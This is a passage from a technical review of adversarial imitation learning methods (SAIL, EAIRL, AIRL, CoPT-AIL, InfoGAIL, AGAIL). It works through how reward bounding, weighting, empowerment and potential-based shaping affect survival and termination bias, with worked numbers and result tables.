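| Pair | w | D | Product, w · D | Sum, w + D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the demonstrations | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.475 | 1.45 |
| Far away, wrongly rated | 0.007 | 0.9 | 0.006 | 0.907 |

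With D alone as the reward, the agent would receive almost twice as much for the unfamiliar behaviour as for good imitation. With the product, it would receive only about 1 per cent as much. The sum also rewards good imitation more, but it still gives the unfamiliar behaviour 63 per cent as much reward, so without discounting, 17 steps of it would yield more total reward than ten steps of good imitation.

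The discriminator would eventually correct this mistake, because D falls in that region once the agent's visits enter the training data. The weight mainly protects the agent until then. But if an expert-like pair falls between two recorded moments and gets a w of 0.1, that mistake lasts for the whole of training, and the agent loses 90 per cent of its reward there.

### The two propositions

Wang and colleagues support the product with two propositions about how the reward improves with the number of expert pairs, n. Proposition 1 covers pairs outside the expert's support, which ought to earn nothing. It assumes that each of these bounds holds with probability at least 1−δ:

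w ≤ c₁ ln(1/δ)/nᵃ  and  D ≤ c₂ ln(1/δ)/nᵇ

Here c₁ and c₂ are constants, and the exponents a and b measure how quickly each estimate improves with more data. Then, also with probability at least 1−δ, the bounded reward satisfies

w · D ≤ min(c₁/nᵃ, c₂/nᵇ) · ln(1/δ)

The reward for behaviour outside the support shrinks at least as fast as the better of the two estimates, because neither factor exceeds 1 and so their product can't exceed either of them.

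Proposition 2 covers pairs that the expert does visit, where w should be 1. If w is within c₁ ln(1/δ)/nᵃ of 1 with probability at least 1−δ, then with the same probability

|w · D − D| ≤ c₁ ln(1/δ)/nᵃ

With enough data, weighting therefore leaves the adversarial reward almost unchanged where the expert goes.

These results also explain why the two signals are multiplied rather than added. With a sum, the bound outside the support would add the two errors, so it would shrink only as fast as the slower estimate converges. In preliminary experiments, adding the signals worked noticeably worse than multiplying them.

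Wang and colleagues conclude that SAIL needs no more expert data than GAIL. The propositions support a narrower claim, because they compare upper bounds on a reward, not the policies that agents learn from it. The exponent b is unknown. Theory gives a = ½ for a kernel-based version of RED, so four times the data would halve the bound, but the neural-network version has no such guarantee. The argument also requires the adversarial reward to be bounded above, and −ln(1−D) is not.

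Proposition 2 implies that SAIL inherits D's survival bias on the expert's own path, because a perfect imitator with w near 1 still earns about 0.5 at every step. Neither proposition concerns episode length.

### Bounding and weighting on simulated robots

Wang and colleagues tested SAIL on six robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, using TRPO, an on-policy algorithm. The agents had four demonstrations per task, or 80 for the humanoid, and saw only every twentieth step of each one. Wang and colleagues ran both GAIL and SAIL with and without the bound, to separate the effect of the bound from that of the weight.

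| Task | GAIL | Bounded GAIL | SAIL | Bounded SAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,013 | 3,413 | 3,330 | 4,176 | 4,821 |
| Humanoid | 8,781 | 10,133 | 9,293 | 10,590 | 10,413 |
| Hopper | 3,827 | 3,811 | 3,825 | 3,812 | 3,778 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,605 | 4,510 | 4,748 | 4,632 | 4,160 |
| Walker2d | 5,295 | 5,388 | 5,293 | 5,439 | 5,506 |
| Reacher | −9.1 | −8.3 | −7.5 | −7.4 | −3.7 |

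On Ant, bounded SAIL scores 3,163 points more than GAIL, but most of that gain does not require the closeness score, because bounding the reward alone adds 2,400 points. Weighting alone adds 2,317, but it adds only 763 once the reward is bounded. With a score of 1,013, GAIL's robot again appears to be standing still, and either change seems to be enough to get it walking.

The bound may help because −ln(1−D) grows without limit as D approaches 1, so a few pairs with D near 1 can dominate the return. When D rises from 0.5 to 0.999, the positive reward increases tenfold, to 6.9, while the bounded reward only doubles. But the benefit probably depends on the rest of the implementation. In Wang and Li's experiments with PPO, agents beat the expert on Ant with either formula.

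The humanoid results give a stronger reason for using both changes. With GAIL, the humanoid occasionally falls, which the average score doesn't show, and scores have a standard deviation of 3,113 points across test episodes. Bounding alone reduces this to 1,859, weighting alone leaves it at 3,190, and the two together reduce it to 52. The four methods differ little on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d.

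The table shows the best of five trained agents for each method, averaged over 50 test episodes. The standard deviations therefore measure how consistent one selected agent is, not how reliably the method produces such an agent. This selection strengthens the evidence that GAIL fails on Ant, since none of its five agents did better, but it may overstate how well the successful methods usually perform. Bounded SAIL also does better on Ant, Humanoid and Reacher in the learning curves, which average all five runs.

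None of these tasks can show whether SAIL reduces survival bias, because an agent never has to end an episode in order to succeed.

### Hovering in Lunar Lander

Wang and colleagues tested for survival bias in Lunar Lander, using ten human demonstrations. They used the ordinary game and a version with early endings disabled, so that every episode ran until the time limit.

| Method | Ordinary game | No early endings |
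|---|---|---|
| RED | 14 | −39 |
| GAIL | 258 | 170 |
| Bounded GAIL | 251 | −69 |
| SAIL | 257 | 238 |
| Bounded SAIL | 263 | 257 |
| Human expert | 254 | 254 |

Without early endings, both versions of SAIL did much better than the corresponding version of GAIL. The effect of bounding on GAIL is uncertain, because a table in the paper's appendix swaps the 170 and the −69. Weighting helps both versions whichever order is right.

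The agent trained with GAIL landed from some starting positions but hovered at the goal from others. Wang and colleagues call the hovering survival bias, though it can't be survival bias in the strict sense, because it did not prolong the episode.

A more likely cause is that the reward was too flat around the goal. Wang and colleagues compared the rewards for different actions when the craft was touching the ground. Bounded SAIL gave a much higher reward for doing nothing, which is how the expert finishes a landing, than for the other actions. GAIL and RED also favoured doing nothing, but by a much smaller margin.

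A small difference in reward between landing and hovering matters because an attempt to land can end in a crash. Suppose D is 0.5 for resting on the pad, 0.45 for hovering and 0.05 after a crash, and that each condition lasts for the rest of the episode. With D as the reward, trying to land has a higher expected reward than hovering only if the probability of a crash is below 11 per cent. If the weights are 0.95, 0.2 and 0.01, the rewards become 0.475, 0.09 and 0.0005, and trying to land is better as long as the probability of a crash is below 81 per cent.

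The demonstrations may have made the problem worse. The expert's score is identical in both versions of the game, which suggests the demonstrations came from the ordinary one, where a landing ends the episode. If so, they contain few steps at rest, whereas an agent that lands in the altered game rests until time runs out. Suppose resting makes up 2 per cent of the expert's steps and 60 per cent of the agent's. The ideal D for resting is then 0.02/0.62, or about 0.03, so the discriminator penalises the agent for staying on the ground. If the agent takes off again, its share of resting steps falls and D for resting rises.

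Such a cycle would also fit the way all the adversarial methods, including SAIL, alternated between landing and partly hovering during training. The cause may not be specific to this game, since *C-GAIL* (2024) describes oscillating training curves as a common problem with GAIL. SAIL's fixed weight should dampen the swings, but D keeps changing.

### Why the cure is partial

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that SAIL only partially addresses survival bias, and they think its non-negative reward probably causes the swings. The reward's sign alone can't explain them in a game of fixed length, but it does matter in the version where only a successful landing ends an episode early. In that version, they report scores of 261 for SAIL, −7 for GAIL and 110 for GAIL with an absorbing state. This is better evidence that SAIL reduces survival bias than the test without early endings.

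SAIL can still fail in such a task if hovering looks even moderately familiar. With the values above and γ = 0.99, landing earns 0.475 once, while hovering indefinitely returns 100 × 0.09, or 9.0. Landing has the higher return only when w · D for hovering is below about 0.005. If the discriminator outputs 0.05 for hovering, for example, w must be below 0.095. SAIL's success therefore depends on low scores for every way of delaying the end of the episode, whereas an absorbing state assigns a value to the end itself. Wang and colleagues report that the two methods are compatible when the time limit is known.

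Replacing D with the log-odds reward could reverse the effect of the weighting, because a small weight brings a negative reward closer to zero. A pair near the demonstrations with D = 0.4 and w = 0.95 would receive a reward of −0.385, while one far away with D = 0.1 and w = 0.007 would receive −0.015. Early in training, when its rewards are mostly negative, an agent would then do better by moving away from the demonstrations. Subtracting a constant after the multiplication would avoid this reversal, but the designer would have to choose the constant for each task.

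### Training the closeness score against the agent

Later methods build information about the agent into the closeness score. Li and colleagues add a predictor trained on the agent's behaviour and subtract a small multiple of its score from the expert score. This lowers the reward for familiar behaviour early in training, when the agent is still far from the expert and needs to explore.

Blondé and colleagues argue that RED falls short because it learns only from examples of good behaviour. Their method, Noise-Guided Transport, trains the predictor to match the random target on the expert's pairs and to miss it on the agent's, by minimising

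E_expert[L] − E_agent[L]

The reward is first computed as exp(−L), as in RED with σ = 1, and then rescaled, which replaces the hand-set constant. The method thus uses a single score where SAIL uses both w and D. It reached the expert's level on the main set of simulated robots and learned to control a humanoid from as few as 20 recorded transitions. Training collapsed without a limit on how steeply the networks' outputs could change.

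Before rescaling, this reward also lies between 0 and 1, so it can bias the agent toward survival, as D does. Tests on the simulated robots would not reveal that bias. A version of Lunar Lander in which only a landing ends the episode would be a more demanding test.

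## Adding empowerment, the information between actions and next states

A learned reward can also favour only the demonstrated movements, which makes it of little use once those movements stop working, for example when a robot loses the use of two legs. Qureshi, Yip and Boots (2018) tried to prevent this in *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by using empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions affect what happens next. They call the method empowerment-regularised adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (EAIRL).

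The bias they target is a reward fitted too closely to a few demonstrations, not survival or termination bias. They argue that an agent trained only to match the expert behaves too narrowly for the learned reward to work well elsewhere, because the discriminator has little except near-copies to compare with the expert. An agent that also prefers states from which it can reach many others should visit more states and so give the discriminator more to learn from.

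### Empowerment in two small states

The empowerment of a state s is the largest possible mutual information between the action taken there and the state that follows:

Φ(s) = max over w of I(a; s′ | s)

Here w(a|s) can be any distribution over actions, not only the agent's policy. The definition comes from earlier work on agents that learn without an external reward. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) applies it to sequences of K actions, so an agent seeking empowerment moves to where it can reach the most states within K steps. EAIRL uses K = 1.

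Suppose an agent can go left or right. In an open corridor, the two actions lead to different squares. If the agent picks each half the time, the uncertainty about its action is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. Seeing the next square removes all of that uncertainty, so empowerment is also 0.693. At the bottom of a pit, both actions leave the agent where it was, so the next state provides no information about the action and empowerment is zero. If the corridor is icy and the agent slides the wrong way 10 per cent of the time, empowerment is 0.368.

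Outside such examples, the calculation needs p(a|s,s′), the true probability that a given action produced the observed change, and this depends on unknown dynamics. Mohamed and Rezende replace it with an inverse model q(a|s,s′), a network that guesses the action from the states before and after. Start from the definition of mutual information, then add and subtract ln q:

I(a; s′ | s) = H(a|s) + E[ln p(a|s,s′)]

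= H(a|s) + E[ln q(a|s,s′)] + E[ln p(a|s,s′) − ln q(a|s,s′)]

The last term is the average KL divergence between p and q, which is never negative. Dropping it gives a lower bound:

I(a; s′ | s) ≥ H(a|s) + E[ln q(a|s,s′)]

The bound is exact when the inverse model is perfect. For an agent that goes left and right equally often, it takes these values:

| State | Inverse model | Average ln q | Bound | True information |
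|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | Gives the true action probability 1 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Corridor | Gives the true action probability 0.9 | −0.105 | 0.588 | 0.693 |
| Corridor | Gives both actions 0.5 | −0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Pit | Gives both actions 0.5 | −0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| Pit | Always gives left 0.9 | −1.204 | −0.511 | 0 |

A poor inverse model gives the corridor as low an empowerment estimate as the pit, so early in training the estimate depends on the model's accuracy as much as on the state.

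Mohamed and Rezende show that the best w for a given inverse model is proportional to exp(βE[ln q]), where β is a temperature that EAIRL sets to 1. Empowerment is then ln Z(s), where Z(s) is the sum of exp(E[ln q]) over all actions. With a perfect inverse model, each action in the corridor contributes 1, so Z is 2 and empowerment is 0.693. In the pit, each action contributes 0.5, so Z is 1 and empowerment is zero.

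Empowerment estimates are harder to interpret for robots, whose actions are continuous. In a simulator without noise, the next state usually identifies the action exactly, and the true mutual information is then infinite. The estimate stays finite only because the inverse model predicts a spread of actions, so it partly measures how narrow that spread is.

### The four learned parts

EAIRL trains four networks together:

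1. The inverse model q(a|s,s′) learns to predict the agent's actions by minimising the squared error.
2. The empowerment function Φ(s) learns to minimise the mismatch penalty described below.
3. The reward r(s,a) learns as part of the discriminator.
4. The policy π(a|s) learns from the discriminator's reward, less a multiple of the mismatch penalty.

Only the discriminator sees the demonstrations. The other parts train on the agent's own behaviour.

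The mismatch penalty comes from the formula for the best w. Taking logarithms gives E[ln q] = ln w + Φ(s) when β is 1. Qureshi and colleagues put the policy in place of w and penalise any difference between the two sides:

l(s,a,s′) = |ln q(a|s,s′) − ln π(a|s) − Φ(s)|ᵖ

Performance was similar with p = 1 and p = 2. In the corridor, if the inverse model is perfect and the agent goes each way half the time, the penalty is |0 + 0.693 − 0.693| = 0.

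Replacing w with the policy weakens the estimate, because Φ then depends on what the agent does. Suppose the agent goes left 90 per cent of the time. With p = 2, the penalty is smallest at Φ = 0.325, which is the information under that policy, though the corridor's empowerment is still 0.693. If the agent always goes left, the penalty is zero at Φ = 0. So the penalty can't be relied on to widen a policy that has already narrowed.

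The discriminator has a fixed structure:

D(s,a,s′) = exp f / (exp f + π(a|s)), with f = r(s,a) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discriminator's log-odds are f − ln π(a|s), which the policy receives as its reward. This structure comes from Fu and colleagues' AIRL, which has a freely learned function where EAIRL has Φ. Qureshi and colleagues consider that function too unconstrained to give the full benefit of shaping, so they tie it to empowerment. To keep training stable, the discriminator takes Φ(s′) from a copy of the empowerment network that is a few rounds old.

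The signs in the paper are worth checking before implementing the method, because the printed policy objective adds the mismatch penalty while the text and appendix subtract it. The paper's summary of GAIL also defines D as the agent's probability, whereas D in the formula above is the expert's.

### Potential-based shaping

The term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) is a form of potential-based shaping, which adds hints to a reward. A designer gives each state a potential, and the agent gains reward when it moves to a state with higher potential and loses reward when it moves to one with lower potential. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that such a term leaves the best policy unchanged, and that any other added reward may change it unless one knows more about the environment.

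The proof rests on a cancellation. Over an episode of N steps, each state's potential enters once with a plus sign, when the agent arrives, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. Only the two ends survive:

Σ γᵗ[γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The agent doesn't choose where it starts, so it can't influence Φ(s₀). If Φ is zero at the end, every policy therefore gets the same total from shaping. For example, with γ = 0.99, a path with potentials 0, 2 and 4 followed by an end at 0 gets shaping rewards of 1.98, 1.96 and −4, whose discounted sum is exactly zero. Going back and forth gains nothing either, because leaving a state cancels the gain from reaching it. Grześ (2017) notes in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that earlier, cruder bonuses taught agents to keep revisiting the same rewarding area.

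### A non-zero potential at the end

If the final state has a potential of its own, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) remains in the return, and the agent can influence both N and s_N. With γ = 0.99 and Φ = 5 at the end, ending at step 10 adds 4.52 to the return, while ending at step 100 adds only 1.83. This is termination bias, caused by a term that was supposed to be harmless. With Φ = −5, the same amounts are subtracted, so the agent gains by ending later.

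The potential can also make the agent prefer the wrong final state. In an example by Grześ, one final state gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, while another gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. The shaped rewards for reaching them are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the state with no reward whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.10. Grześ had earlier proposed giving the last step no shaping reward, but that only moves the problem to the state before the end. Setting the potential of the final state to zero fixes the problem, and this must also be done when an episode stops at a time limit. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each transition removes the potential added by the previous one, and no transition follows the last one to remove what it added.

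An absorbing state like the one in DAC also solves the problem, whatever its potential. If Φ is 5 there, each step adds 0.99 × 5 − 5, or −0.05. These losses continue forever, and their discounted sum at the moment of entry is −5, which exactly cancels the bonus for arriving.

The pseudocode for EAIRL never sets Φ to zero at the end of an episode. The older copy of Φ adds a smaller error, because the potentials cancel only if a state has the same potential when the agent arrives as when it leaves. If Φ has risen by 0.1 everywhere since the last copy, the reward for each step is 0.099 lower, which slightly favours short episodes until the next update. Grześ notes that changing potentials are acceptable under mild conditions. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), how fast they can change without destabilising the learner is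 still unresolved.

### Does the agent earn a reward for empowerment?

If shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, it can't by itself make an agent seek empowerment. Qureshi and colleagues argue that the mismatch penalty changes this. Subtracting the penalty (with p = 1 and a weight of 1) from the discriminator's reward, they get

r(s,a) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) − ln π − [ln q − ln π − Φ(s)]

The two Φ(s) terms cancel, leaving γΦ(s′), a bonus for moving to states with high empowerment. The paper treats the remaining logarithms as a term that controls the policy's randomness.

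Such a bonus would no longer be potential-based shaping, and it would introduce survival bias. If every state is like the corridor, the bonus is 0.686 per step, almost the same as the positive reward from a discriminator that has learned nothing.

But the derived reward still contains −ln q, and when the penalty is small, ln q is close to ln π + Φ(s). Substituting this brings −Φ(s) back and returns the reward to ordinary shaping, so the empowerment bonus disappears as the penalty shrinks. The cancellation also requires ln q to be larger than ln π + Φ(s). When it is smaller, the expression inside the absolute value changes sign, and −Φ(s) doubles instead of canceling.

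EAIRL may therefore work more by keeping the policy varied, or by speeding up learning through better hints, than by making the agent seek influence. Qureshi and colleagues did not run EAIRL without the penalty or with a freely learned potential, so their experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

### Why rewards fail in a new environment

Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged in one environment can make a learned reward wrong in another. Suppose the reward depends on the state and the action. In training, going left takes the agent from a state with potential 4 to one with potential 5, so with a discount factor of 0.99, shaping adds 0.99 × 5 − 4 = 0.95 to the reward for "left". If a wall later blocks that move, the agent stays where it is and correct shaping would add −0.04, but the learned reward still includes the 0.95. An agent that pushed against the wall forever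 would collect a discounted total of 95 from shaping.

Fu and colleagues designed AIRL to avoid this by letting the reward depend only on the state, so it can't encode where an action led under the old dynamics. A separate function handles the shaping and is discarded after training. If the true reward also depends only on the state, and the environment meets a condition on how its states connect, AIRL recovers the true reward up to a constant. In tests on small random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, the state-only reward matched the true one, and an agent retrained on it after a change in the dynamics performed perfectly. An agent retrained on a reward that could also depend on the action did little better than random.

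A state-only reward is limited because many true rewards depend on the action. For example, walking robots usually receive a penalty for using large forces, which a state-only reward can't express. EAIRL lets the reward depend on actions again and relies on empowerment to keep the reward general. It has no guarantee like AIRL's, so the evidence for it is experimental.

### The altered maze and the disabled ant

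Qureshi and colleagues used two tests from the AIRL paper. In the first, a point moves through a small maze to a goal. The only way past the central wall is on the left during training and on the right during testing. In the second, the four-legged Ant learns to run forward, and the experimenters then disable its two front legs. The intact robot can run sideways, but the disabled one has to turn round before it can crawl. In both tests, a new agent trains in the altered environment on the reward learned in the original one.

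The table gives average scores over five runs in each paper. An agent trained on the true reward shows what is achievable.

| Reward used for retraining | Maze, AIRL paper | Maze, EAIRL paper | Ant, AIRL paper | Ant, EAIRL paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | −8.45 | −4.98 | 315.5 | 432.7 |
| AIRL, states only | −8.82 | −8.07 | 130.3 | 175.5 |
| AIRL, states and actions | −31.2 | −19.28 | −41.4 | 46.1 |
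| EAIRL | | −7.01 | | 348.4 |

On the disabled Ant, EAIRL reached 81 per cent of the score obtained by training on the true reward, while state-only AIRL reached 41 per cent. The two scores differ by 173 points, more than seven times the standard error of the difference. State-only AIRL also reached 41 per cent in the original AIRL paper, so Qureshi and colleagues do not seem to have run a weakened version of it.

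The maze result is weaker. EAIRL scored about one point higher than state-only AIRL, closing a third of the gap to the true reward. In Fu and colleagues' runs, state-only AIRL was already within 0.4 points of the true reward, which leaves little to improve. The scores for the true reward differ so much between the papers that the mazes, or the training on them, must have differed.

Copying the expert's policy instead of learning its reward doesn't solve either task. Fu and colleagues moved a trained GAIL policy into the altered environments, where it scored −29.9 in the maze and −58.8 on the Ant.

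Some of EAIRL's advantage on the Ant probably comes from including actions in the reward. Qureshi and colleagues report that robots trained on the state-only reward moved aggressively and sometimes flipped over after a few steps, as one would expect if nothing discouraged large forces. But AIRL with actions scored only 46, so the rest of the advantage must come from the empowerment function, the mismatch penalty or the training settings.

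The settings could plausibly explain the results. For these tests, Qureshi and colleagues gave the mismatch penalty a weight of 1 and the bonus for a random policy a weight of 0.1, while the competing methods kept the values recommended in their own papers. A more random policy would also expose the discriminator to more varied behaviour, with or without empowerment.

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that later studies found poor transfer with AIRL in some settings. They attribute this more to the reinforcement learning algorithm than to AIRL itself. They recommend an on-policy algorithm for learning the reward and an off-policy one for retraining, and report large improvements from this change alone.

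Their theory gives a condition for recovering a state-only reward up to a constant. Let P be the matrix of transition probabilities between states under the best policy, and I the identity matrix. The condition is that the rank of P − I is one less than the number of states, which means that there is only one set of states in which the agent can remain forever. They show that random environments almost always meet this condition, but those environments allow a move from any state to any other. A task with separate absorbing states for success and failure would not meet it.

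### Imitation without a change of environment

Qureshi and colleagues also tested ordinary imitation, with 20 demonstrations per task and five runs per method.

| Task | Expert | GAIL | AIRL, states and actions | EAIRL | AIRL, states only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,140 | 1,880 | 1,826 | 1,870 | 121 |
| Ant | 935 | 739 | 646 | 641 | 271 |
| Swimmer | 76.2 | 50.2 | 49.5 | 49.6 | 33.2 |
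| Pendulum | −100.1 | −116.0 | −118.1 | −116.3 | −134.8 |

The EAIRL paper describes EAIRL, GAIL and AIRL with actions as performing similarly. That is accurate for three of the tasks, but on Ant EAIRL scored 13 per cent below GAIL, a difference much larger than the variation between runs. EAIRL did not beat GAIL on any of these tasks, so its benefit lies in transfer.

These scores are weak evidence about the effect of empowerment, because the mismatch penalty had a weight of only 0.001, a thousandth of its value in the transfer tests. Qureshi and colleagues reduced the weight to make the policy converge faster. At full weight, the penalty presumably kept the agent from copying the expert closely, which suggests that no single weight suits both close imitation and transfer.

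The experiments also don't test the stated aim very directly. If EAIRL prevents a reward from overfitting to a few demonstrations, its advantage should grow as the demonstrations become fewer, but the imitation tests all used the same number. All the inverse reinforcement learning methods had another safeguard, since their discriminators trained on the agent's behaviour from the previous 20 rounds rather than only the latest one.

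### Starting from a shaped reward

The shaping that makes a reward unsuitable for transfer can be useful when the environment stays the same. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses it to explain why adversarial imitation gains so little from a good starting policy. Researchers often train the policy by behavioural cloning first, but it gets worse as soon as adversarial training begins. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the final gap between agent and expert, with one term for the error in the starting policy and another for the error in the starting reward. Cloning reduces only the first term, because the discriminator still starts random and gives the cloned policy a poor reward signal.

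Demonstrations can't determine the true reward exactly, since many rewards explain the same behaviour. Xu and colleagues prove that a shaped version of it is enough to compare policies. If Φ is zero after the last step, shaping lowers every policy's value by the same amount, the average potential of the starting state. For example, if two policies have values of 10 and 7 under the true reward and that average is 4, their values under the shaped reward are 6 and 3, and the difference is still 3.

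A suitable shaped reward is easy to find. Assume the expert is soft-optimal, meaning that it chooses better actions more often but never rules any out. Its probability of taking action a is then exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)), where Q is the value of the action and V the value of the state. Taking logarithms and writing Q as the reward plus the value of the next state gives

ln π_E(a|s) = r(s,a) + E[V(s′)] − V(s)

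The logarithm of the expert's policy π_E is therefore the true reward plus a shaping term with V as the potential. A cloned policy approximates π_E, so its logarithm can serve as the starting reward, and one round of cloning provides both the policy and the reward. Xu and colleagues call this method CoPT-AIL. Fu and colleagues had already derived this logarithm as the reward AIRL learns when the reward can depend on actions, and rejected it because it is tied to the training environment.

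Besides a soft-optimal expert, the guarantee requires a finite number of states and actions, and episodes that all have the same number of steps, H. It also depends on a constant C, the largest ratio, across states, of how often the cloned policy visits a state to how often the expert does. If the clone spends 10 per cent of its time in a state where the expert spends 0.1 per cent, C is at least 100. If the clone reaches a state the expert never visits, the bound gives no guarantee.

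Up to constant and logarithmic factors, CoPT-AIL has a better bound than standard adversarial imitation once the number of demonstrations reaches C√(|S||A|H²/K²), where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, H is the number of steps and K is the number of training rounds. With 100 states, 4 actions, 50 steps, 100 rounds and C = 2, this threshold is 20 demonstrations. The proof assumes that every reward lies between 0 and 1, although the starting reward is the logarithm of a probability, which is never positive.

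That sign does no harm when all episodes have the same length, but it could matter when lengths vary. Suppose the clone gives each of two good actions a probability of 0.5, so every good step has a reward of −0.693, the same as the negative reward at D = 0.5. If the clone gives an action that ends the episode a probability of 0.001, that action has a reward of −6.9, which is slightly better than the total of −6.93 for ten more good steps. An exact soft-optimal policy avoids this because it gives ending the episode a probability low enough to reflect everything the agent would lose. A clone trained on a few demonstrations may overestimate that probability, which would introduce termination bias.

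Xu and colleagues tested CoPT-AIL on eight tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated robots, with three runs per method. It learned at least as fast as six other imitation methods on all eight tasks. On four of them, including two with the one-legged Hopper, it came close to the expert with much less practice than the others. They also tested the algorithm without pretraining and with only the policy pretrained. Pretraining the policy alone helped little and made learning unstable on two tasks. Pretraining both the policy and the reward made learning faster and steadier, most clearly on two tasks with a two-legged walker. This supports their diagnosis that the random starting reward is the main obstacle to fast learning. They did not test pretraining the reward alone, so it is unclear whether the cloned policy is needed.

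## Mutual information with the expert's actions and trajectories

Empowerment doesn't use the demonstrations, but two other methods use mutual information to learn more from them. InfoGAIL tries to identify the different styles in demonstrations that mix several, and action-guided imitation uses demonstrations in which some of the actions are missing. Neither method targets survival or termination bias, but both reward the agent for information at every step, which can itself introduce a bias.

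### A hidden code for each style

Some drivers overtake on the left and others on the right. GAIL treats recordings of both groups as the work of one expert, so its agent may learn a blend of the two styles. *InfoGAIL* (Li, Song and Ermon, 2017) gives the policy an extra input, a code c, which the algorithm draws at random at the start of each episode and keeps fixed throughout. With two styles, c is 0 or 1, and each value should come to produce a different style.

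GAIL alone gives the policy no reason to use the code. InfoGAIL therefore adds the mutual information between c and the trajectory τ that the agent produces. A network Q guesses the code from the trajectory, which gives the same kind of lower bound as the inverse model does for empowerment:

L = H(c) + E[ln Q(c|τ)] ≤ I(c;τ)

Whole trajectories of camera images would take too much computation, so in practice Q guesses from a single state-action pair. With D as the expert's probability, the objective is

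min over π and Q, max over D: E_π[ln(1−D)] + E_expert[ln D] − λ₁L − λ₂H(π)

Here H(π) measures the randomness of the policy, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. The information term is the loss that trains Q to guess the code. It also gives the policy a reward of λ₁ ln Q(c|s,a) at each step, which is higher when the code is easier to guess from the behaviour.

The demonstrations don't appear in L. A car that hit the left barrier under one code and the right barrier under the other would still get the full bit of information. Only the discriminator makes the two behaviours resemble human driving. L also doesn't determine which code stands for which style, but this is harmless because the labels are arbitrary.

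### What the code separated

The clearest test of the information term is a small experiment in which an agent moves across a plane at constant speed and the demonstrations trace three kinds of circle. GAIL and InfoGAIL both had a three-way code as input, but only InfoGAIL had the information term. GAIL's agent drew circles without separating the three kinds, while InfoGAIL's drew one kind for each code.

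The driving tests used camera images from a racing simulator. In one task the expert overtook on the left or right, and in the other it took a bend in the inside or outside lane. Each task had 80 recordings of 100 frames. Li and colleagues trained Q only on the agent's behaviour, then used it to guess the style of single state-action pairs from the human recordings. Q classified 81.9 per cent of the overtaking pairs correctly, and almost all the pairs from the bend. On overtaking, a simple clustering method scored 55.4 per cent and an image classifier, presumably trained with the correct labels, scored 90.8 per cent.

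If Q mistakes each style for the other equally often, its 81.9 per cent accuracy amounts to 0.32 bits per pair. A single pair may often be ambiguous, since the frames before a car pulls out probably look much the same in both styles.

Without the information term, the overtaking agent passed on the right and then swung sharply left once it was ahead. Li and colleagues attribute this to the discriminator, which receives only one state-action pair at a time. Most pairs in such a manoeuvre resemble something in the recordings, even if no driver ever performed the whole of it. The information term discourages such mixed manoeuvres because they make the code harder to guess.

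A reviewer for NIPS, the conference that published the paper, thought the abstract overstated the result and would not have called these two tasks different driving styles.

The distances that the cars covered are poor evidence for the information term. In the overtaking and bend tests, the agent also received a constant reward at every step, a deliberate survival bonus to keep it on the road. In a separate test, the agent labelled InfoGAIL covered an average distance of 1,227, against 1,204 for the human and 914 for GAIL. But none of the agents in that test had a code, and the differences came from a replay buffer, a Wasserstein discriminator and an extra reward for speed.

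InfoGAIL also requires the designer to fix the number of codes and their frequencies in advance, and a wrong choice makes the two parts of the objective conflict. Suppose the experts overtake on the left 90 per cent of the time, but the two codes are equally likely. If the agent always overtakes on the left under one code and on the right under the other, the mutual information is one bit, but the agent overtakes on the right five times as often as the experts. The agent could match the experts by overtaking on the left all the time under one code and 80 per cent of the time under the other. If the side is all that distinguishes the codes, the mutual information is then only 0.11 bits. A large λ₁ would therefore pull the agent away from the experts' behaviour.

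### Guidance from incomplete recordings

A video of someone lifting a cup shows the movement but not the forces behind it. In *Adversarial Imitation Learning from Incomplete Demonstrations*, Sun and Ma (2019) propose action-guided adversarial imitation learning (AGAIL), a method for recordings that contain every state but only some of the actions.

Its discriminator sees only states. Sun and Ma justify this by assuming that the true reward depends mainly on states. A second network, the guide, handles the expert's actions wherever they are available. It ties the expert's action a_E in a demonstrated state s_E to the action a that the agent's policy chooses in the same state. The estimate has the same form as InfoGAIL's:

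L = H(a_E) + E[ln Q(a_E|a,s_E)]

With D again as the expert's probability, the full objective is

min over π and Q: −λ₁H(π) − λ₂L + max over D of { E_π[ln(1−D(s))] + E_expert[ln D(s)] }

The weight λ₁ applies to the policy's randomness and λ₂ to the information. As in InfoGAIL, the information is a loss for Q and a reward for the policy. The reward at each step is

r = αD(s) + βQ(a_E|a,s)

This uses Q itself, although the bound contains ln Q. Sun and Ma set α to 1 and β to the share of actions available, so that the guide has less weight when it has less data. Their printed formula needs correcting because they define D as the probability that a sample came from the agent, and a reward that rises with D would encourage the agent to be easy to tell apart from the expert.

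They recorded demonstrations from an agent trained with TRPO on the true reward, removed actions at random, and trained each method six times. When no actions are available, the method reduces to GAIL on states alone.

| Task | All actions | 75% | 50% | 25% | None | GAIL, all actions | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 18 | 197 | 194 | 198 | 188 | 189 | 196 |
| Hopper | 1,000 | 1,400 | 1,500 | 2,700 | 2,600 | 2,500 | 2,600 |
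| Walker2d | 2,300 | 2,600 | 2,300 | 2,200 | 2,000 | 2,300 | 2,400 |
| Humanoid | 586 | 571 | 549 | 542 | 545 | 509 | 524 |

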